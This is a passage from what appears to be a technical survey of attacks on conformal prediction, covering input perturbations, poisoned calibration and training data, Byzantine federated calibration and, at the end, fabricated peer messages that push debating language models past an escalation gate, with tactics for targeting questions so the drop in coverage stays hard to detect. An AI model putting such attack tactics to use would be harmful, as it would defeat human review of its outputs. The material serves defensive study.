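| 0.75 | 99.7% | 10.00 |

The jump in the last row probably occurs because the calibration set was too small. A 99.7% target needs about 370 calibration images, and each run had about 205. This is the same problem as asking for 95% coverage from nine scores. A larger calibration set should produce smaller prediction sets at this radius.

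On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the sets averaged 14.0 labels at a radius of 0.06 and 18.2 at 0.12. At the smaller radius, only 13.9% of sets had at most one label, so a gate that acts only on single answers would escalate most images. RCP1's main advantage is speed. For 5,000 ImageNet images and a large model, it took under three minutes, while BinCP took almost six hours to produce sets of similar size with 128 copies per image.

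In return, the operator has to keep the noise unpredictable. The RCP1 guarantee is an average over random draws, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break coverage if the draws are fixed. The attacker may know the model and the clean image, but the system must draw new noise after the attacker chooses the altered image. The guarantee applies to a single draw, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can resubmit the same image, with new noise each time, until the gate accepts a wrong answer.

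*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), by the same three researchers, applies a similar trade-off to single answers. Ordinary smoothing can certify that no permitted change would alter the model's answer to a given image, but this takes about 2,000 model runs per image. The paper replaces the certificate with a faster test, calibrated on unlabelled images, which guarantees only that, on average, the system approves an altered answer for at most a chosen share of inputs. With that share set at 5%, the standard method certified 70% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14, and the faster test approved 56% with 51 runs per image. A gate could use either method to decide when to act, but a certified answer can still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the attacker didn't change it.

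### Verified and Lipschitz-bounded networks

Operators can avoid random noise by analysing the network itself. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, by Jeary and colleagues, uses neural-network verifiers, programs that calculate guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. In one version, the operator calibrates as usual and runs the verifier on each new image. An answer stays in the set if its score could be below the threshold anywhere in the region around the received image, because that region contains the clean image.

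In the other version, the operator uses the verifier to find the highest score that each calibration image's correct answer could reach under a permitted attack, and sets the threshold from these scores. The new image's worst-case score is exchangeable with them, and no permitted attack can push its actual score any higher. All the extra computation happens before deployment. Verifiers can handle several ways of measuring the size of a change, but Massena and colleagues report that the computation required grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers. They could not apply the method to ImageNet.

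Massena and colleagues instead train the network so that the bound is easy to calculate. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. They use networks with L = 1 and the score

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f(x)_y − c)/T),

where f(x)_y is the network's raw output for label y, and c and T are constants. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a change of length ε moves the score by at most b = ε/(4T). With T = 0.1, a budget of 0.048 gives b = 0.12. Raising T reduces b but also pushes the scores of different labels closer together, so a given margin lets in more of them.

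For changes of length up to 0.02 on ImageNet and a 90% target, Massena and colleagues' sets averaged 111 labels, while CAS, with 1,024 noisy copies, returned all 1,000. Their Lipschitz method took 0.012 seconds per image and CAS took 7.9. CAS was at a disadvantage with so few copies, and RCP1 shows a better result for smoothing, with 14 labels at a radius of 0.06, three times as large. However, the networks differ, and the Lipschitz guarantee doesn't rely on hidden random draws. The Lipschitz sets contained the correct label for 97.4% of clean images, so even for these small changes they were larger than a 90% target requires without an attack.

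In these results, the size of a change is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Many attacks instead limit the change to each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes every value by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74. The largest radius in the table with fewer than ten labels per set is 0.50. A guarantee at that radius therefore doesn't cover an attacker with a limit of 8/255 per value, which several experiments in the previous section allowed.

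### Calibrating on attacked images

The defender can instead attack the calibration images and compute the threshold from the resulting scores, which takes less computation. If the real attacker uses the same procedure at the same strength, the attacked calibration and test images are exchangeable, and the usual coverage guarantee holds. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies what happens when the strengths differ.

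Let ε_cal be the strength of the calibration attack and ε_test the strength of the real one. Qian and Xing treat both as small and approximate the model as linear around each image. In the simplest case, the model is equally sensitive to changes in every image, with a gradient of length G. If g is the density of the correct answers' probabilities at the threshold, their first theorem bounds the shortfall in coverage by

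2(ε_test − ε_cal) · G · g,

plus error terms that remain even without an attack. For any fixed real attack, calibrating on a stronger one raises the threshold and with it the coverage.

An operator who doesn't know ε_test can't choose ε_cal to make this gap zero, so exact coverage is unattainable. The second theorem instead allows coverage to differ from the target by up to β. Error terms aside, coverage stays within that tolerance as long as ε_test is within β/(2Gg) of ε_cal. The interval of tolerable attacks has length β/(Gg) whatever the value of ε_cal, so calibrating on a stronger attack moves the interval towards stronger attacks without lengthening it. An operator concerned about security may not mind losing the weaker end, where coverage is above the target and the sets are larger than necessary.

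In the experiments, the target coverage was 90% and β was 2 percentage points. For one vision transformer, a type of image classifier, adversarially trained at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, calibrating at 8/255 kept coverage within the band for test attacks from 6/255 to 11/255. Calibrating at 16/255 gave a slightly longer interval, from 14/255 to 20/255. Qian and Xing report such widening across their datasets, although their theorem predicts a constant length.

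Their results also depend a lot on how the model was trained. The calibration attack had a strength of 8/255 in every row below.

| Training attack | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, test attack 8/255 | Coverage, test attack 14/255 | Set size at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
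| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

Without adversarial training, the sets contain about eight of the ten labels and are nearly useless. The two models with the strongest training have small sets, but their coverage falls to around 70% when the test attack is weaker than the calibration attack. The linear approximation predicts the opposite. A plausible explanation is that these models learned to recognise traces of the attack, since their coverage rises as the attack gets stronger. An attacker could then reduce coverage by using less of the budget.

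### What survives a stronger attack

Qian and Xing use the fast gradient sign method for training, calibration and testing. Like ACE, it changes every pixel in one step according to the sign of a gradient. An attacker who takes many small steps within the same limit can usually raise the correct answer's score further. If the calibration attack takes one step and the real one takes a hundred, the scores they produce are no longer exchangeable, even though both attacks have a strength of 8/255.

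A calibration attack that raises the threshold can only raise coverage, whatever attack the system later faces, because a higher threshold never removes an answer from a set. The position of the tolerance band is not guaranteed against every attack, because the operator measured it with one particular attack. Calibrating on a stronger attack, with more steps and several starting points, would give a safer threshold, but coverage would still depend on whether the real attacker has a better method.

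Qian and Xing mention a preliminary trial in which Gendler and colleagues' smoothing method failed to maintain coverage on CIFAR-100 when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. This is weak evidence against smoothing, because the method's guarantee applies only to changes whose total length is within a set limit, and an 8/255 attack can be far longer than the limits for which smoothing gives useful sets.

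In the single-author preprint *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) calibrates on simulated attacks and tests this approach against an attacker who responds to the model. The system uses a language model to classify network traffic from features such as packet counts and connection times, some of which the attacker controls. Li randomly changes the attacker-controlled features in the calibration data, corrects any inconsistent combinations, and computes the threshold from the results. Coverage is guaranteed if the real changes come from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

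An attack developed on a substitute model, without the true labels, left coverage close to its target. A stronger attacker queried the target model's score for the correct label after every change and reduced coverage by up to 19 percentage points. The operator had varied the right features, but at random, while the attacker selected the harmful changes.

Li's second method gives the model only features that the attacker can't change, directly or indirectly, so the attacker can't influence the score and b is exactly zero. This requires deleting both the attacker's own fields and any fields calculated from them. A version that left in the calculated fields still lost 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points of coverage. When those were removed too, none of 180 attack attempts changed the model's input. Accuracy on clean traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, because the deleted features had also helped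 to identify attacks.

### A probability distribution over attacks

A defender may have some idea of what attackers are likely to do without being able to set a firm limit. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, express this knowledge as a probability distribution p(x′ | x, θ), where x is the clean input, x′ is the input the system receives, and θ is the set of model parameters. The distribution can combine several known attacks with uncertainty about their settings.

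One of their defences, applied while the model is in use, uses the distribution to infer which clean inputs could have led to x′, then averages the model's predictions over them. Suppose x′ could have come from a cat picture or a dog picture, both equally common, and the defender thinks x′ is three times as likely if the original was the cat. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the cat picture and 0.2 for the dog picture, the combined probability is 0.725. A defender who thinks attackers mostly disguise dogs as cats might reverse the weights, which would lower the probability to 0.375. The method is hard to apply to real images because it requires a model of clean images and the probability that a complicated attack would produce exactly x′.

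The other defence is applied during training. The defender samples possible attacks for each training example and fits the model to predict the correct label from the altered inputs. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which a single worst-case attack has probability one and the model's parameters have a single fitted value. If the attacks are sampled from a Gaussian noise distribution, the framework leads to randomized smoothing. Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can also protect against types of attack outside that distribution.

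Neither defence guarantees the coverage of a prediction set, but an operator can use the same kind of distribution for calibration. Drawing a random attack from it for each calibration example makes coverage reach its target on average over that distribution. Suppose 90% of the probability is on a weak attack that leaves coverage at 92%, and 10% is on a strong attack that reduces it to 72%. The average is exactly 90%, but an attacker who can choose will always use the strong attack. Calibrating this way is valid against attackers who don't react to the defence, such as those running old scripts whose frequencies the operator has measured. Against an attacker who does react, the operator needs adequate coverage under every attack in the distribution, which again requires the worst-case bound.

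### Who sets the budget, and what happens when it is wrong

All of these methods require the operator to assume a value for the budget ε, and clean calibration data can't show whether the assumption is right. Image researchers usually justify a small budget by requiring that people not notice the change. This justification is weaker for a system with a gate, because nobody looks at the images that the gate accepts. A budget is better justified when it follows from how the system works, as with Li's features that the attacker can't alter.

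If the budget is too small, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the operator assumed b = 0.12 and set the threshold at 0.70, but the attacker can add 0.25 to the correct answer's score. The answer is then certain to stay in the set only if its clean score was at most 0.45. Six of the nine calibration scores are that low, which suggests that coverage could fall from 80% to about 60%.

That estimate reuses the scores that determined the threshold, which can make it too optimistic. Massena and colleagues found this kind of error in a theorem by Gendler and colleagues on how far coverage can fall under attack, and again in the paper that introduced CAS. Their own method uses a separate set of labelled images. For each ε, the operator calculates the highest score an attack could give each correct answer and counts how many of these scores stay within the threshold. After a correction for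 sampling error, this gives a lower bound on coverage that holds for all values of ε at once, with a chosen probability such as 99.99%. The operator can use the resulting curve to see how far coverage could fall if the attacker's budget were, for example, twice as large as assumed. The method doesn't require larger prediction sets, but it doesn't show what the attacker's budget is.

If the budget is too large, every user gets larger sets than necessary, even when no one attacks. On CIFAR-10, raising the radius for RCP1 from 0.06 to 0.50 nearly doubled the average set size, from 2.68 to 5.30 labels. All of these guarantees also assume that the attacker has not tampered with the calibration data, which the operator uses to compute the threshold.

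## Calibration data that the attacker has altered

The threshold in split conformal prediction is a single score picked from a sorted list, so an attacker who can change the list can move the threshold. Operators often get labelled examples from contractors, users or partner organisations, any of which might supply false ones.

In the nine-score example, the operator takes the eighth score, 0.58, to get 80% coverage. Suppose an attacker replaces the highest score, 0.83, with 0. The other scores each move up one place, so the eighth is now 0.47, originally the seventh. Coverage falls to 70% on average. A question with probabilities of 0.54, 0.43, 0.02 and 0.01 used to yield two answers and go to a human. It now yields one, and the gate acts on it even if the correct answer is the one with probability 0.43.

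The attacker can also plant high scores. Replacing 0.04 and 0.09 with two scores of 1 raises the eighth score to 1, so every prediction set contains every answer and every case goes to a human.

The attacker can do this by changing labels alone. Suppose the score of 0.83 comes from a hard question where the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.17 and a wrong answer 0.75. If the attacker relabels the question with that wrong answer, its score becomes 0.25. This lowers the threshold to 0.47, just as a score of 0 would, because only the order of the scores matters.

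### Choosing a higher score from the list

Suppose the operator knows that the attacker has replaced at most k of the n calibration scores. Let r be the usual rank, (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and let s be the score at that rank in the original list, which the operator can't see. At most r − 1 of the original scores are below s, and the attacker can have put at most k more there, so at most r + k − 1 of the received scores are below s. The received score at rank r + k is therefore at least s. An operator who uses that score as the threshold keeps at least 1 − α coverage, whichever scores the attacker replaced and whatever values they used instead.

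With n = 1,000 and a 90% target, r is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, rounded up to 901. If k = 20, the operator uses rank 921 instead. The following table gives the average coverage for several values of k, calculated from the ranks assuming no scores tie.

| k | No repair, k low scores planted | Repaired rank | Repair, no attack | Repair, k high scores planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 901 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
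| 20 | 88.0% | 921 | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| 49 | 85.1% | 950 | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 85.0% | 951 | 95.0% | Every answer in every set |
| 99 | 80.1% | 1,000 | 99.9% | Every answer in every set |
| 100 | 80.0% | None | Every answer in every set | Every answer in every set |

At k = 99, the operator has to use the highest score in the list. At k = 100, the required rank is 1,001, which is beyond the end of the list. The attacker may have removed the 100 highest scores, so the operator can't tell from the list how high the threshold should be, and only a set with every answer is certain to reach 90%. If the operator used the highest remaining score anyway, coverage could be as low as 89.9% at k = 100 and 70% at k = 300.

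For small k, the repair enlarges the sets only slightly. At k = 20, they are as large as those of an unattacked system calibrated for 92%. But the repair also makes an underconfidence attack easier. Without it, the attacker needs 100 high scores to make the sets useless. An operator who allows for k = 50 uses rank 951, and 50 planted high scores are enough to fill that rank and every rank above it. The repair protects coverage up to k = 99, but the sets are certain to remain useful only up to k = 49.

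*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* proves a more general version. The operator considers every calibration set that the attacker could have turned into the received one, and uses the highest threshold that any of them would give. The original set is one of these, so the threshold is at least as high as the one it would give. If the attacker can give k items any score, this is the same as moving up k places. If the attacker can change only labels, or only make small changes to the inputs, a smaller increase may be enough, but the operator has to solve an optimisation problem to find it. If the attacker can also alter new inputs, the operator can combine the corrected threshold with the margin b from the previous section.

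### Attackers who can only add entries

The 20-place correction assumes that the attacker chooses which scores disappear. An attacker who can add examples but can't change existing ones is much weaker. Suppose the operator receives 1,000 scores, 20 planted and 980 honest. For 90% coverage, the threshold must be at least the honest score at rank 981 × 0.9, rounded up, which is 883. At most 20 planted scores can lie below it, so the score at rank 903 among all 1,000 is high enough. Without any correction, planted low scores reduce coverage only to 89.8%, compared with 88.0% when the attacker replaces the 20 highest scores.

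Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, study a random version of this attack, in which each calibration example comes from the attacker's distribution with probability δ and from the honest one otherwise. They describe a correction by Barber and colleagues, in which the operator calibrates for an error rate of α(1 − δ) instead of α. If the prediction sets miss a share m of honest items, their error rate on the mixed data is at least (1 − δ)m, so keeping that rate at or below α(1 − δ) keeps m at or below α. For δ = 0.02 and α = 0.1, the target error rate is 0.098, which again gives rank 903. Zhang and colleagues prove that no smaller correction works in every case, even with a very large calibration set.

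They also calculate the worst possible effect on a regression model, whose prediction set is an interval around a forecast. With a 90% target and a very large calibration set, planted low scores can reduce coverage to (0.9 − δ)/(1 − δ), which is still 88.9% when δ is close to 0.1. Planted high scores can raise coverage to 0.9/(1 − δ). This reaches 100% at δ = 0.1, where the attacker can start making the intervals as long as they like. This breakdown point always equals α, so a higher coverage target makes the system easier to disable. With a 99% target, false entries need to make up only 1% of the calibration data.

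Accidental contamination usually does less damage than deliberate tampering. In an experiment on predicting the age of shellfish, Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of contamination that more closely resemble natural errors, including noisier labels and shifted values. Most of them lengthened the prediction intervals less than planted extreme scores did.

Some corrections use more information about how the errors arose. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) considers wrong labels that make the prediction sets larger than necessary. It assumes that, among items with the same true label, the corruption doesn't depend on the input. The operator can then estimate the excess coverage from the contaminated data and shrink the sets to remove it. The assumption holds if a careless annotator mislabels a random tenth of the cat images, but not if an attacker relabels only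 the cat images that are hardest to classify.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can also change prediction sets by altering the training data rather than the calibration data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) add altered images to the training data to change the size of the prediction sets for chosen target images. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's model or training data, but trains a similar model on public data and uses it to design the altered images. The attacker uses a formula to estimate how each change to the training images would alter this model, which avoids retraining it after each one.

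On CIFAR-10, the target images' prediction sets contained an average of 2.0 labels when the operator used one minus the probability as the score. After the attacker altered 2% of the training images, by at most 16/255 per pixel value, the sets shrank by 48%, to slightly more than one label on average. Random noise on the same number of images shrank the sets by less than 32% in every comparison. The attack also shrank the sets by 49% under Gendler and colleagues' smoothing method, whose guarantee covers only changes to new inputs. Three existing defences against training-data poisoning weakened the attack on the one-minus-probability score, but the sets still shrank by 34% to 39%.

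Coverage stayed close to that of the unpoisoned model. The conformal guarantee holds for any model, even a poisoned one, as long as the attacker hasn't altered the calibration data and doesn't know them. Moving up k places in the list of scores can't correct for this attack, because none of the scores is false. The harm falls on the target images, which are too few to change average coverage much.

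### Separate models and majority votes

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, aim to protect each individual prediction set against both kinds of poisoning. Their method divides the calibration data into parts and computes a threshold from each part, and each threshold gives its own prediction set. An answer enters the final set only if enough of these sets contain it. An image's pixel values alone determine which part it belongs to, so adding or deleting one image affects only one part. Modifying an image can affect two parts, the one it leaves and the one it joins.

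The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The main CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000 images for calibration and 9,000 for testing. With 22 parts and a 90% target, the voting rule requires an answer to appear in at least 18 sets, so an answer that appears in all 22 survives four corrupted parts but not five. Each addition, deletion or changed label counts as one change to the calibration data. With four changes, more than 93% of the final sets were certain to keep all their answers. With 15 changes, more than 87% were certain not to gain any.

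These certificates apply to single images, which can matter to a doctor looking at one patient's prediction set. They are less useful for protecting average coverage. If up to 7% of sets can lose an answer, the certificate alone allows coverage to fall from the measured 90.2% to about 83%. With four false labels, the operator could keep 90% coverage by using rank 905 instead of 901.

The proof that the voting sets reach 90% coverage on clean data also has a problem. Scholten and Günnemann treat the 22 votes as independent, but all of them concern the same new image, and a hard image is likely to fail in many parts at once. Suppose each part contains nine images, the minimum for a 90% target. Each threshold is then the highest score in its part, and the correct answer gets 18 votes only if its score is no higher than the fifth-lowest threshold. This happens about 84% of the time. In the experiment,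 the parts contained about 45 images on average, and the measured coverage was on target. An operator using this method should measure coverage on trusted data instead of relying on the theorem.

To protect against training poisoning, they divide the training data in the same way and train a classifier on each part. An answer's score then depends on how many classifiers vote for it. With 100 classifiers, the average set on CIFAR-10 grew to 3.18 labels, compared with 0.94 when only the calibration data were divided. With four changes to the training data, just over 34% of sets were certain to keep all their answers. Li and colleagues' smallest attack altered 0.5% of the training data, which is more than 200 images on CIFAR-10.

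With three changes to the training data and three to the calibration data, the figure was just over 31%. The method works worse on harder datasets because each classifier is trained on so few images. On CIFAR-100, dividing the training data into ten parts reduced each classifier's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average prediction set contained more than 42 of the 100 labels. Starting from a pretrained model makes the sets smaller, but the guarantee then does not cover the pretraining data.

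### How an operator could justify a value of k

A cap on each person's contributions gives k directly. If each contributor can supply at most five of the 1,000 calibration items, and at most four contributors are dishonest, k is 20. The cap works only if contributors can't open extra accounts, so the operator has to verify who they are.

The problem is harder in federated calibration, where organisations such as hospitals keep their data private and report only scores or summaries. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes malicious participants who report the lowest possible scores, the highest possible scores, or their true scores with random noise added. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers nearly the same three attacks. If 50 hospitals each report 20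 scores, one dishonest hospital controls 20 of them (k = 20), and five control 100, which is enough to reach the breakdown point at 90% coverage.

*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a method for estimating the number of malicious participants when the operator doesn't know it. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how similar the honest participants are, because a hospital with unusually easy cases might honestly report the same scores as an attacker. The k-place correction uses only the scores, so it would also work for a language model that an operator calibrates on user feedback. But the experiments described here used other kinds of model, and there seem to be no comparable tests on language models' calibration data.

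An operator can't find k by inspecting the scores alone. Any list of 1,000 scores could be an unaltered sample with few hard questions, or one in which an attacker has replaced 20 high scores with ordinary low ones. Any calculation based on the list gives the same answer in both cases, although k is 0 in the first and 20 in the second. Deleting high scores because they look like outliers can lower coverage, since hard questions produce high scores without any attack. An operator who deletes the 20 highest scores from an unaltered list and recalibrates on the remaining 980 reduces coverage to about 88%.

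A trusted sample would help detect the alteration, but it has to be large. Replacing 20 scores reduces coverage from 90% to 88%. With 900 trusted items, measured coverage has a standard deviation of one percentage point, so this drop would be barely distinguishable from chance. An operator with that many trusted items could calibrate on them alone.

Some kinds of poisoning are easier to detect. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a test for trigger attacks, in which the attacker adds a pattern to some of the data so that the model later gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. The test compares conformal prediction sets, which almost always share at least one answer when the data is clean. A successful trigger attack forces them to share none. An attacker can lower a threshold without such a pattern by adding a few more entries that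 look like easy questions.

The operator can check records of where each item came from, as well as the scores. Suppose the operator picks 150 of the 1,000 items at random, after the attacker has acted, and compares them with original records that the attacker couldn't change. If 20 items were false, the chance of missing all of them would be less than 4%. Finding no false items would be reasonable evidence that k is below 20, although the coverage guarantee would then also depend on the sample not having missed 20 or more false items by chance.

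An audit of this kind can't reveal items that an attacker deleted. It also can't detect a contributor who submits only genuine, correctly labelled easy questions, because every record matches. The scores on these questions lower the threshold just as false scores would. To prevent this, the operator has to control how items enter the calibration set, for example by drawing them at random from the questions the system receives and having trusted staff label them.

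## Peer messages that break a coverage guarantee in multi-agent language models

In a multi-agent system, several language models work on the same task and read one another's answers before giving their own. The fabricated peer messages described earlier break a coverage guarantee in such a system without altering the question or the calibration data.

Developers let models debate because this often improves their answers. But models also tend to move towards each other's answers, so they can end up agreeing on a wrong one. A system that treats agreement as a sign of reliability will then act on that answer.

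### A gate for models that debate

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built to catch such errors. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debated questions with up to ten options from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. In each of four rounds, every model stated a probability for each option. From the second round on, each model also read a summary of the others' previous answers. The system averaged the three models' probabilities for each option and used one minus the average as the nonconformity score. It computed its thresholds from labelled questions that had gone through the same debate. The gate acts on prediction sets with a single member and escalates the rest, with a full manual review for empty sets.

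Wang and colleagues examined the answers on which all three models agreed after the last round of debate, using a 95% coverage target. The models agreed on the right answer to 3,434 of the 4,158 test questions and on a wrong answer to 586. Many of these errors arose during the debate. The models had initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer.

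The prediction set had more than one member for 480 of the 586 wrong answers, so the gate would have escalated 81.9% of them to a human. It would also have escalated 31.9% of the correct ones. A system that acted on every unanimous answer would be wrong 14.6% of the time. With the gate, it would be wrong on about 4% of the answers it acted on, but seven in ten of the unanimous answers it escalated would be right.

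Simpler rules that look only at the averaged probabilities did about as well:

| Rule for escalating | Wrong unanimous answers escalated | Correct unanimous answers escalated |
|---|---|---|
| More than one answer in the conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top probability below a tuned threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy above a tuned threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% |

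Wang and colleagues therefore see the advantages of conformal prediction as its coverage guarantee and the list of plausible answers it gives the human reviewer. They don't claim that it catches more errors.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. In law, the gate escalated 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers, but also 95.9% of the correct ones. In mathematics, it escalated only 11.4% of the wrong ones. The models were right so often in mathematics that an option needed an average probability of 0.26 to enter the set, compared with 0.003 in law. When all three models confidently chose the same wrong answer in mathematics, a second option rarely reached 0.26.

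The guarantee requires new questions to go through the same kind of debate as the calibration questions. Messages that an attacker inserts only after calibration violate this requirement, while ordinary peer influence doesn't, because it affects both sets of questions.

### Fabricated messages after calibration

Hu and Su consider an attacker who controls one of the agents or the software that passes messages between them. The attacker can't see the target model's weights, its raw output scores (logits) or the calibration data. After the operator has fixed the threshold, the attacker chooses both the messages and the questions to attack.

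The main experiments used four open-weight models from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Hu and Su calibrated on the answers the models gave alone. They then showed each model the same question with six one-line messages from invented peers. Each message had a name and a statement such as "I think this answer is (B)", without any argument.

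The six messages were either all wrong, mixed or all correct. Each of these three cases had a second version in which one speaker held a title such as lab supervisor, for six conditions in total. The table shows coverage averaged over three runs.

| Messages | 90% target | 90% target, one titled speaker | 95% target | 95% target, one titled speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | – | 95.0% | – |
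| All wrong | 73.9% | 74.6% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| Mixed | 94.2% | 93.7% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| All correct | 94.1% | 94.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Only unanimous wrong messages reduced coverage, and the title made little difference. Coverage did not fall with a 99% coverage target, because nearly every prediction set contained all the options.

The three runs gave similar results, with coverage between 73.5% and 74.2% for untitled wrong messages, against a 90% target. All three used the same questions and solo answers and varied only the messages, so their agreement shows that the exact wording matters little but doesn't show that other questions would give the same figure. Coverage fell more, to 69.8%, in a broader test with six models and seven types of task.

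The models differed a lot in how far they followed the messages. The coverage figures below use a separate threshold for each model.

| Model | Answers that switched | Average fall in the correct answer's probability | Coverage with wrong messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.2% | 0.151 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.2% | 0.226 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% | 0.384 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 0.747 | 61% |

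A model's confidence when working alone did not predict this. Without messages, Gemma and Qwen assigned almost the same average probability to the correct answer, 0.753 and 0.765.

### Counting the answers that cross the threshold

In a score-mechanism shift, as Hu and Su define it, the surrounding context changes the distribution of a model's score for a given question, while the distribution of questions stays the same. An attack on an image's pixels, by contrast, changes the input. The operator calibrated on questions alone and promised coverage for questions, so peer messages are treated here as context, though one could also count them as part of the input.

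The loss of coverage can be calculated by counting questions. Let s₀ be the correct answer's score when the model works alone, s₁ its score with the messages, and τ the threshold. Each question belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether s₀ and s₁ are above or below τ. The groups are shown here for one run with untitled wrong messages. The shares for questions that did not change status can be calculated from the other shares.

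| | In the set with messages | Outside the set with messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the set without messages | 70.3% | 19.8% | 90.1% |
| Outside the set without messages | 3.2% | 6.7% | 9.9% |
| Total | 73.5% | 26.5% | 100% |

The 70.3% counts towards coverage both before and after the attack, so it cancels when one subtracts the two:

P(s₀ ≤ τ) − P(s₁ ≤ τ) = P(s₀ ≤ τ < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ τ < s₀).

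The messages push 19.8% of correct answers out of their sets and bring 3.2% into them, for a net loss of 16.6 percentage points. Hu and Su describe the 19.8% as a share of covered items, but the figures are consistent only if it is a share of all items.

This identity holds for any change in scores, so it can't be used to predict how much damage a new attack will do. It does explain why coverage can rise. In one of the mixed conditions, 6.1% of correct answers entered their sets and 2.0% left.

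The low threshold shows how strongly the messages affected the models. In the earlier peer-message illustration, an answer needed a probability of 0.42 to stay in the set, but the actual threshold shared by the four models was about 0.0004. Three of the models were often confidently wrong when working alone, so the operator needed a very low threshold to include 90% of the correct answers. For about a fifth of the items, six short messages pushed the correct answer's probability from above 0.0004 to below it.

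### Choosing which questions to attack

To test a gate like the one Wang and colleagues built, Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the average as a single system. Adding wrong messages to every question, with one titled speaker, reduced the system's coverage from 90.1% to 75.7%. The loss varied across questions, which the table groups by the probability the system assigned to the correct answer without messages, from lowest to highest.

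| Share of questions | Coverage without messages | Coverage with wrong messages |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next 20% | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| Next 30% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| Highest 30% | 100.0% | 97.3% |

Coverage falls most in the second group, where the correct answer was barely inside the prediction set. The lowest group had little coverage to lose because the system was already confident in a wrong answer. In this group, the messages shifted probability away from that wrong answer, mostly to the attacker's answer but often partly to the correct one.

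The 47.4% figure is imprecise. The experiment had about 300 questions, half of them for testing, so the second group had only about 15. Covering one more or one fewer of these changes the group's coverage by nearly seven points. Hu and Su averaged over 2,000 random splits into calibration and test halves, but all the splits drew on the same questions.

An attacker can't pick out this group directly, since that would require knowing the correct answers. Even with an answer key, the obvious choice would be a poor one, because the questions with the lowest probability for the correct answer are those the system already fails to cover. Hu and Su tested three ways of choosing 10% of the questions without a key and compared them with a random choice:

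| How the attacker chooses | Loss of coverage on the chosen questions |
|---|---|
| Lowest confidence reported by the system | 40.2 points |
| Largest prediction sets | 37.9 points |
| Lowest confidence of an outside model, Qwen2.5-32B | 36.4 points |
| At random | 14.3 points |

Targeting low-confidence questions works because they usually have several plausible answers. The correct answer is often among them, so the system covers it, but a modest attack can remove it. On the questions with the lowest reported confidence, the attack reduced coverage from 92.2% to 51.9%. The attacker who used an outside model did nearly as well without querying the system.

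The attack is hard to detect from overall coverage because the chosen questions make up only a tenth of the total. A loss of 40.2 points on them lowers the average by 0.10 × 40.2, or about 4 points, and Hu and Su report a fall from 90.1% to 86.0%. An operator who measured coverage on 150 labelled answers could easily miss a fall of this size, since chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. An attack on every question is easier to detect because it lowers average coverage to 76%. An operator who expected 90% and had the labels to measure coverage would have good reason to investigate, although Hu and Su call that average reassuring.

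The messages in these experiments always promoted a wrong answer, but an attacker without the answer key would sometimes promote the correct one and help the system. An attacker choosing at random among four options would do this a quarter of the time, so the losses above would shrink by at least about a quarter. The attacker could make this mistake less often by promoting an option to which an outside model assigns low probability.

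### When the gate acts on the attacker's answer

A model can switch to the attacker's answer without causing a wrong action, because the gate sends the question to a human if the correct answer also remains in the prediction set. Hu and Su therefore looked at questions where the messages changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, and counted how often the set contained only the wrong answer.

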